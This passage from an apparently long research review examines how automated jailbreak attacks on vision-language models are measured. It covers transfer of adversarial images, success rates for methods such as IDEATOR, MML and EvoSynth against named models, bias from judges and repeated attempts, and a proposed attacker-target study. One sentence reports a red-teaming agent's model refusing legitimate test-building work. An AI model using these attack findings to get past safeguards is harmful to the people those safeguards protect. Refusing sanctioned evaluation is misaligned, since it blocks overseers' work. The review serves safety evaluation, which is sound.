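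One nearly identical model resisted even that. Its developers had first trained the connecting module separately and then together with the language model, whereas in the attacked model they had trained the two together from the start. The researchers think this suggests that how image information enters the language model is critical to transfer.

They also suggest that images give an optimiser too much freedom. They roughly estimate that there are at most 10^100 possible strings of the length that GCG optimises, but about 10^2,000,000 possible images at the size they used. An optimiser can therefore easily find a pattern that works on one model, or eight, but not on others.

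Attacks that carry meaning have less of this freedom. In TreeTeaming and VERA-V, the attacker writes text, and an image generator or editing tool makes a picture that a person could also interpret. As with IDEATOR's pictures, the meaning is much the same for any model that can read text and recognise objects. This might also explain why MAMJ's attacker still worked on targets it hadn't trained on.

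The explanation is plausible but untested, because none of these studies sent both kinds of attack between the same models. Schaeffer et al. say that they failed to find transferable images, and that a different optimisation method might succeed.

### When a weaker target is harder to attack

A weak model can be harder to attack than a strong one when the attack depends on meaning, because the target has to understand it. In a comparison by Li and colleagues, MML's altered pictures nearly always worked on GPT-4o but never on LLaVA-1.5 or DeepSeek-VL. Two other attacks that rely on demanding visual puzzles succeeded 69% and 66% of the time on GPT-4o, but 13% and 5% of the time on LLaVA-1.5.

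Li and colleagues attribute these failures to weak visual reasoning and poor reading of text in images. But they overstate MML's failure on Qwen2.5-VL when they describe it as almost complete, because in their results MML succeeds about 51% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter version.

TreeTeaming's and MML's attacks both worked well on GPT-4o, but only TreeTeaming's transferred to the weaker DeepSeek-VL. The strength of the source model therefore isn't enough to predict whether an attack will transfer to a weaker one. It also matters how much the target model has to do for the attack to succeed.

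Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Why Does Weak-OOD Help?*, studied how far an attacker can alter an input before the target loses track of the request. (Several of them also worked on JPRO.) "OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the examples a model saw in training. They break the success rate into three parts:

A = I × (1 − r) × q

I is the chance that the target still understands the harmful request, r is the chance that it refuses a request it understands, and q is the chance that an answer it doesn't refuse is harmful in the way the attacker wanted. Suppose a strong target understands 95% of attacks, refuses 70% of those, and gives a useful harmful answer in 90% of the remaining cases. The attacks then succeed about 26% of the time. If a weak target understands 30% of attacks, refuses 10% of those, and gives a useful harmful answer in half of the remaining cases, they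 succeed about 14% of the time.

The researchers varied the amount of alteration in three existing attacks on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and ByteDance's Doubao-1.6. A mild alteration typically did better than either none or a strong one. They then tested GPT-5 with rearranged images:

| | Unaltered | Mildest alteration | Strongest alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 97.7% | 91.1% | 85.2% |
| Average harm score | 1.45 | 2.24 | 1.73 |

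GPT-5 refused least often when the alteration was strongest, but its answers were more harmful when the alteration was mild. This is probably because a badly scrambled picture doesn't convey the request clearly enough for the model to answer it.

A comparison of LLaVA-1.5 variants is more relevant to weak targets. The researchers tested one variant with extra safety training that blocked every unaltered attack, but a mild alteration got some attacks past it. Standard versions of LLaVA-1.5 already gave harmful answers to many of the unaltered attacks, so altering the images mostly made them harder to understand. An attacker therefore gains little by disguising requests to a target that rarely refuses.

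Zhou and colleagues suggest that models learn to understand images from very broad training data, but their safety training covers a narrower range, so an unusual input weakens refusal before it weakens understanding. They present this as an interpretation that fits their evidence and don't claim to have shown the cause.

A judge that only labels answers safe or unsafe can easily miss q, the third part of the formula. Llama Guard 3, TreeTeaming's judge, can flag a crude or incomplete answer as unsafe even if it would help nobody, so the near-perfect rates on weak models may overstate the practical harm. A grader like StrongREJECT's would help show by how much. For attacks that fail, evaluators can count refusals separately from misunderstandings. This would also test whether GPT-4o mini refuses more of the attacks developed on GPT-4o or misreads them.

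## What the cases share and whether their numbers can be compared

The success rates in these studies range from about 1% to 100%. Lining them up by the strength of the attacker would be convenient, but the studies differ in almost everything else too. This table shows the models in each one and how much is known about which is stronger:

| Study or system | Attacker | Targets | Which is stronger, and by what measure | Attacker varied alone? |
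|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only study by Panfilov and colleagues | 22 open-weight models | Up to 29 language models | Both directions, by MMLU-Pro | Yes, in over 600 pairs |
| IDEATOR, main test | MiniGPT-4 | MiniGPT-4 | Equal (same model) | No |
| IDEATOR, challenge set | Two Gemini models | 11 VLMs | Attacker probably stronger than GPT-4o mini, the practice target; no measure | No |
| ARMS | GPT-4o | Eight VLMs in the main tests | Attacker probably weaker than Claude 4 Sonnet; no measure | Two swaps, one target each |
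| TreeTeaming | Qwen2.5-72B | 12 VLMs | Attacker stronger than most; no measure | Yes, three attack writers on four targets |
| JPRO | GPT-4.1 | Six VLMs | Attacker probably weaker only than Gemini 2.5 Pro; no measure | Yes, three helper models on up to three targets |
| HACA | A DeepSeek model | Five VLMs | Attacker weaker than GPT-5; no measure | No |
| MAMJ | Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, trained | Three VLMs | Attacker probably stronger than GPT-4o and weaker than the other two; no measure | No, every method used the same base model |
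| VERA-V | Vicuna-7B, trained for each request | Four VLMs | Attacker probably weaker than all four; no measure | Three attackers on 50 requests |

GPT-Red is not in the table because OpenAI mainly tested it on prompt injection and gave no separate success rate for image attacks.

Only Panfilov and colleagues measured the capability gap. For the other studies, the fourth column is based on benchmark scores from elsewhere, release dates and model sizes, so it could be wrong where two models are close in capability.

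The researchers also counted success in different ways:

| Study or system | Attempts per request | Judge | What the success rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only study | 24 or 25 | HarmBench classifier, outside the attack loop | Requests that any attempt broke, using the best attack method |
| IDEATOR, main test | 21 | People | Requests that any attempt broke |
| IDEATOR, challenge set | One per ready-made sample | A Gemini model | Samples that worked |
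| ARMS | Up to 29 queries | GPT-4o, which also guided the attack | Average harm score on StrongREJECT; requests with the top mark on the legal and policy tests |
| TreeTeaming | Five per strategy, up to 15 strategies | Llama Guard 3 | Successful attacks divided by queries; unclear how strategies combine |
| JPRO | 35 messages, plus restarts | GPT-4o, which also guided the attack | Requests with the top mark for both harm and relevance |
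| HACA | 10 | GPT-4.1 | Requests with a harm score of 4 or 5 out of 5 |
| MAMJ | Two rounds | GPT-4o, which also supplied the training rewards | Requests with a harm score of 4 or 5 out of 5 |
| VERA-V | Up to 40 | Two judges, averaged | Requests that any attempt broke |

The VLM systems use the same basic loop, and most allow many attempts and use another model as the judge. These similarities make their results look more alike than they are.

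### When a comparison is sound

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, asked when a difference between two attack success rates (ASRs) is meaningful. They treat an ASR as an estimate of the probability that a given kind of attack, on a given population of harmful requests, gets an answer that meets a given definition of harm. A comparison is sound if it meets two conditions.

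They call one condition conceptual coherence, which means that the two probabilities have to be worth comparing. A doctor wouldn't compare two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under an old one, however many patients took part. The other condition is measurement validity, which means that each ASR has to measure its own probability accurately. Requests that aren't harmful, or a judge that makes mistakes, can prevent this.

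Generation Exploitation, an attack on Llama 2, leaves the request unchanged and alters the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. Its reported success rate was 89%, compared with 31% for GCG. But Generation Exploitation collected 392 answers per request and kept the most promising one, while GCG collected one. A request with a 1% chance of success per answer has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 answers.

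Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much the settings themselves mattered by collecting 49 answers per request at each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single answer stayed around 20%, except at the most random settings. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose as the settings became more random. Most of the attack's apparent power therefore came from asking many times.

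They also tested Llama 2 7B on 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, without using any attack. When they sampled 50 answers per request at a very random setting, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had reached 88%, although with a different judge. They recommend that anyone who reports best-of-N results show that the attack beats simply repeating the request.

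The 83% probably also reflects how mild many of those requests were. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests about political activities and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one, be borderline for seven, and be plainly allowed for two. Repetition might succeed much less often on a harder set of requests.

Few pairs of VLM results in the tables meet the first condition. IDEATOR reached 94% with 21 attempts at MiniGPT-4, and people judged the answers. HACA reached 97.71% with ten attempts at GPT-5, and GPT-4.1 judged the answers. ARMS's 93.3% against Claude 4 Sonnet is an average harm score, not a share of requests.

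An overall success rate also depends partly on how many requests of each type the test contains. In Cui and colleagues' tests against GPT-4o, IDEATOR succeeded on 90% of the requests about illegal activity and 27% of those about government decisions. MAMJ's tests included requests for legal, financial and health advice, and IDEATOR did badly on all three, but HACA's tests left them out.

Comparisons within one study are usually safer because the requests and the judge are the same, but the attacks may still get different numbers of rounds. In MAMJ's tests on GPT-4o, the four fixed attacks succeeded on 10% to 14% of requests with one round each, while IDEATOR succeeded on 62% with three. The extra rounds may account for some of that gap. MAMJ had only two rounds, so the difference in rounds can't explain its lead over IDEATOR.

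### Attempts and sample size

An attack with an independent 10% chance of success on each attempt succeeds on 10% of requests with one attempt, 93% with 25 and 96% with 30. Going from 25 attempts to 30 changes the success rate little, but the rates for one attempt and 25 attempts differ so much that they could be mistaken for those of two different attacks.

Real attempts aren't independent. The main reason is that requests differ in difficulty, so a failure is a sign that the next attempt will probably fail too. Suppose that half the requests have a 20% chance per attempt and the other half have none. The average chance is still 10%:

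| Attempts | Every request has a 10% chance | Half have a 20% chance, half have none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% |
| 25 | 93% | 50% |
| 30 | 96% | 50% |

This also explains what Chouldechova and colleagues saw at the more random settings. The average chance of success per answer barely changed, but more requests went from almost no chance to a small one, and many of those succeeded at least once in 49 attempts.

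An attacker's attempts can also depend on one another. The attacker may reword the same idea several times, so that later attempts add little, or it may learn from a refusal and improve. In either case, the formula can't predict a 25-attempt result from a one-attempt result, so evaluators need to run the attempts and publish the success rate after each one.

Small samples also make the success rates hard to compare. If an attack succeeds on 49 of 50 requests, the measured rate is 98%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 90% to 99.6%. (This uses the Wilson method, which works better than the usual textbook formula for rates near 100%.) In the test of HACA's planner, random choice succeeded on 47 of 50 requests and the planner on all 50. Their intervals overlap, at roughly 84% to 98% and 93% to 100%.

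Panfilov and colleagues also used 50 requests per pair of models. A pair with a success rate of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%, which is too wide to rank two similar attackers on one target. Their conclusions are more reliable because they are based on hundreds of pairs.

These intervals cover only the sampling error from which requests were chosen. A judge that flags too many answers will bias the result, and a larger sample will narrow the interval without correcting that bias.

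### What the judge adds

A judge's mistakes can make two equally vulnerable targets look different. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. With one answer per request, the expected result is

measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which 50% of each of two targets' answers are truly harmful and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from both. The measured rates are 46% and 60% if the judge flags 76% of harmful and 16% of harmless answers from one target, but 90% and 30% from the other. The judge's accuracy alone doesn't reveal this difference because it is the same for both targets.

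The same formula shows that a cautious judge can lower the measured success rate. Chao and colleagues found that Llama Guard missed 47% of jailbreaks and flagged 7% of harmless cases. With those error rates, a true success rate of 50% would appear as 30%.

Changing the judge can even reverse which of two models appears more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion. With a rule-based judge, the attack succeeded 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

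Evaluators can correct for these errors if people label some of the answers:

α = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example with two targets, this gives 50% for both. But the labels have to come from each target and each type of attack, because the judge's errors may differ between them. Some attacks confuse the target, so it gives rambling or invented answers, which judges tend to flag as harmful. A weak VLM that misreads a picture could easily produce such answers.

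Several of the judge models in the second table also had another role. In the IDEATOR benchmark, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking helped refine the challenge attacks, then judged the answers, and was also a target, with a measured ASR of 71%. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that models favour their own output when they act as judges. This bias could lower an ASR if the judge overlooks harm in an answer that resembles its own, or raise it if the judge rates such an answer as more complete.

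Evaluators sometimes use one model as both attacker and judge because few models will do the work. In Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, the researcher Dheekonda says the model running a red-teaming agent sometimes refused to build legitimate tests because it classified the operator's goal as harmful. For a study of Llama Scout, the researchers therefore used Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.5 in both roles.

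The threshold for success varies too. HACA and MAMJ count a score of 4 out of 5 as a success, while JPRO and the policy tests in ARMS require a 5. This choice can change the results considerably. In the ARMS check, the success rate was 78% or 97% depending on the threshold. Which threshold is better depends on the purpose. On one published five-point scale, a 4 means that the answer contains clearly forbidden content but not everything the attacker asked for. Someone checking compliance with a content policy would count that answer, while someone estimating practical danger might not.

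People judged all the main results for IDEATOR, 200 answers for TreeTeaming and 50 answers for ARMS, but none for MAMJ. For best-of-N results, the most useful answers to check are those counted as successes.

### Thirty-seven attacks in one framework

A common framework removes some of these differences. *OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides one with 37 attacks and uses it to test 20 recent models. It reports results for 35 attacks on the ten models that are VLMs. The other ten were tested with only the 26 text attacks.

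The 49.14% success rate in the abstract of *OpenRT* is the average across all the models, as the paper's introduction suggests. The abstract says leading models have average success rates "as high as 49.14%", which sounds like the highest average for any model, but the averages for single models run from 13.44% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 72.46% for DeepSeek-V3.2, a text model.

DeepSeek-V3.2 filled nearly every attacker role, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B handled attacks that require a model to process images. Google's Imagen 4 Fast generated the images. GPT-4o mini scored the answers, and only a 5 out of 5 counted as a success. The requests came from HarmBench. There were probably 200 of them, since every published rate is a multiple of half a percentage point.

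Wang and colleagues therefore kept the requests, the judge, the threshold, the image generator and the attacker models the same. These results are for three of the VLMs:

| Attack | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (text) | 38.5% | 13.0% | 74.5% |
| X-Teaming (text) | 75.5% | 47.5% | 86.5% |
| EvoSynth (text) | 99.0% | 74.0% | 100.0% |
| IDEATOR (images) | 31.5% | 17.0% | 80.0% |
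| MML (images) | 4.5% | 75.0% | 40.5% |
| Average of all 35 attacks | 22.9% | 13.4% | 33.3% |

PAIR and EvoSynth both use an attacker model, but PAIR's success rate against GPT-5.2 is 38.5% and EvoSynth's is 99.0%. The scaffold can evidently change the success rate by about 60 percentage points without a better attacker model. Many of the researchers who reported these results also built EvoSynth, so a test by another team would be useful.

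The attacks differed in how many attempts they made. Against GPT-5.2, an attack called GPTFuzzer made 9,705 calls and used 9.4 million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write), while several simple attacks used fewer than 200,000 tokens. More effort didn't guarantee success, since GPTFuzzer succeeded only 11% of the time. But the results don't show how the attacks that used fewer tokens would have done with as many.

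A low rate may also mean that an attack never ran properly. OpenRT records an attack as a failure if the software hits an error. AutoDAN-Turbo, one of the text attacks, succeeded 83.5% of the time against Mistral Large 3 but 3% or less against seven of the other nine VLMs. The published rates don't show whether those seven models resisted the attack or whether the attacker model refused or produced unusable output.

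Averages over attacks depend on which attacks the framework contains. Across the 26 text attacks, the average is 11% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 26% for GPT-5.2. Across the nine image attacks, the order reverses, with 19% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 15% for GPT-5.2. Without one of those image attacks, MML, the averages are 12% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 16% for GPT-5.2, and Claude Haiku 4.5 looks safer again.

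IDEATOR's results show that an attack's success rate in one study is a poor guide to its rate in another. Wang and colleagues measured 80.0% against Gemini 3 Pro Preview, while Cui and colleagues measured 56.7% for the same attack on the same model. Wang and colleagues got the higher rate despite using a stricter threshold and, most likely, an older attacker. The two studies also used different requests, judges and image generators, and possibly different numbers of attempts, so there is no way to tell which difference mattered.

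OpenRT can't show whether a stronger attacker does better, because the attacker models stayed the same throughout. Testing this in OpenRT would be fairly easy, though, since users can replace any component by editing a configuration file.

### A capability measure for VLMs

The capability gap between attacker and target is harder to measure for VLMs than for text models. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning in text, so a model that cannot process images can still do well on it. Qwen3-235B and its later vision version have nearly the same score, which would make them equally strong attackers by that measure, but only the vision version can check whether an image came out as intended.

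A single exam score can't represent all the abilities that matter in a target model. Besides language, at least two others matter. The target has to understand the picture, or an attack that depends on the picture can't work. It also has to recognise harm in the picture and refuse. Refusal varies with the kind of picture, since the models that Li, Zhang and colleagues tested refused pictures of harmful writing more readily than pictures of harmful scenes.

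Safety training can also make a model much harder to attack while its general ability stays about the same, so the change may not show up in exam scores. Training InternVL3-38B on ARMS's attacks cut X-Teaming's success rate by 65 points but lowered the model's score on MMMU-Pro, the exam in images and text, by only 3.5.

Fortunately, researchers don't need a perfect measure of the target to find out whether stronger attackers do better. Panfilov and colleagues fitted a separate line for each target, in which the target's own score never changes. Their equation can be rewritten as

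logit(ASR) = k × logit(attacker's score) + c

The constant c includes everything about the target, such as its exam score, its ability to interpret images and its safety training. The slope k depends only on how success changes from one attacker to the next. A good measure of the target is needed only to predict results on an untested model.

Researchers still need to decide how to score the attacker. MMLU-Pro is a reasonable start, because the attacker mostly writes text and the results could be compared with the text-only ones. Researchers could then add MMMU-Pro and check whether it improves predictions for attackers left out of the fit. If it doesn't, seeing the images probably matters little for that scaffold, as the ARMS test with a blind attacker also suggested.

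Three separate numbers for each target would be more informative than one combined score: an image-understanding score, the refusal rate for plain harmful requests in text, and the refusal rate for the same requests as pictures. Refusal of plain requests is only a rough guide, as Claude 4 Sonnet's results in the study by Hagendorff and colleagues showed.

### The missing grid

There appears to be no VLM study that tests a wide range of attackers, ranked by measured ability, against a wide range of targets, though a recent or little-known one could exist. TreeTeaming and JPRO come closest. Each tests three attacker models against up to four targets, but neither measures the attackers' ability or removes their refusals.

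Two other studies offer partial evidence. *Visual Exclusivity Attacks* (2026) trained a small attacker, Qwen3-VL-4B, against different VLMs and tested each trained version on the other VLMs. Like VERA-V's transfer test, this varies the model the attacker was trained against, not the attacker's strength. *SIRAJ* (2025) ran Qwen3-8B with and without its reasoning mode against three AI agents, and reasoning gave a clear advantage. This comparison is cleaner than one between two unrelated models, but the target agents were text-based.

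A proper grid could start with about six attackers that can read images, drawn from at least two model families and spread evenly over the range of exam scores. As in the text-only study, the researchers would have to deal with refusals before the test, or they would partly be measuring willingness to attack rather than ability. The targets should include some weaker than every attacker and some stronger. It would also help to include two versions of one model that differ only in safety training.

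Every attacker would use the same scaffold, image generator and number of attempts. A prompt that researchers have refined on one model may suit that model best, which may partly explain why Qwen3-235B did poorly in ARMS. Spending the same amount of time refining the prompt for each attacker would be fairer. Running a second, simpler scaffold on some of the pairs would show whether the slope depends on the scaffold.

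The judge should come from a developer with no model in the grid and should play no part in the attacks. Panfilov and colleagues found that a better judge inside the attack loop didn't improve PAIR's attacks, so a separate, weaker judge can guide the attacker. People should then label a sample of answers from every target.

For each attempt, the researchers would record what happened:

- The attacker refused or broke the required format.
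- The image generator refused or drew the wrong thing.
- The target refused.
- The target answered but had misunderstood the request.
- The target gave a harmful answer, with its score.

Most of the VLM studies group the first four together as failures, so their results don't show whether a weak attacker writes poor attacks or can't follow instructions.

To check understanding, the researchers could show each target the picture in a separate conversation and ask a neutral question, such as what it shows or which words appear in it. They could then report success rates for all attacks and for those whose pictures the target could read. *Visual Exclusivity Attacks* does something similar by counting an answer as a success only if it serves the harmful goal and makes practical use of what the image shows. That definition would exclude attacks that succeed through the text alone, so it suits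 some questions better than others.

Two controls would complete the design. The first sends the plain request as many times as the attack is allowed to try. The second sends the attacker's text with a blank image, because Zhang, Feng and colleagues found that attaching a blank image changes how often some models refuse.

Such a study would be feasible for a well-equipped laboratory. Testing six attackers against six targets, with 100 requests and ten attempts per request, would require 36,000 attacks. TreeTeaming needed 78.4 seconds to generate each attack. At that rate, the study would take about 784 hours, or a little over two days with 14 attacks running in parallel. The success rate for a single pair of models would be uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction. An attacker's average over all six targets would be uncertain by about four points, or somewhat more because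 the same requests are used for every target. That should be precise enough to detect an effect as large as the one found in text.
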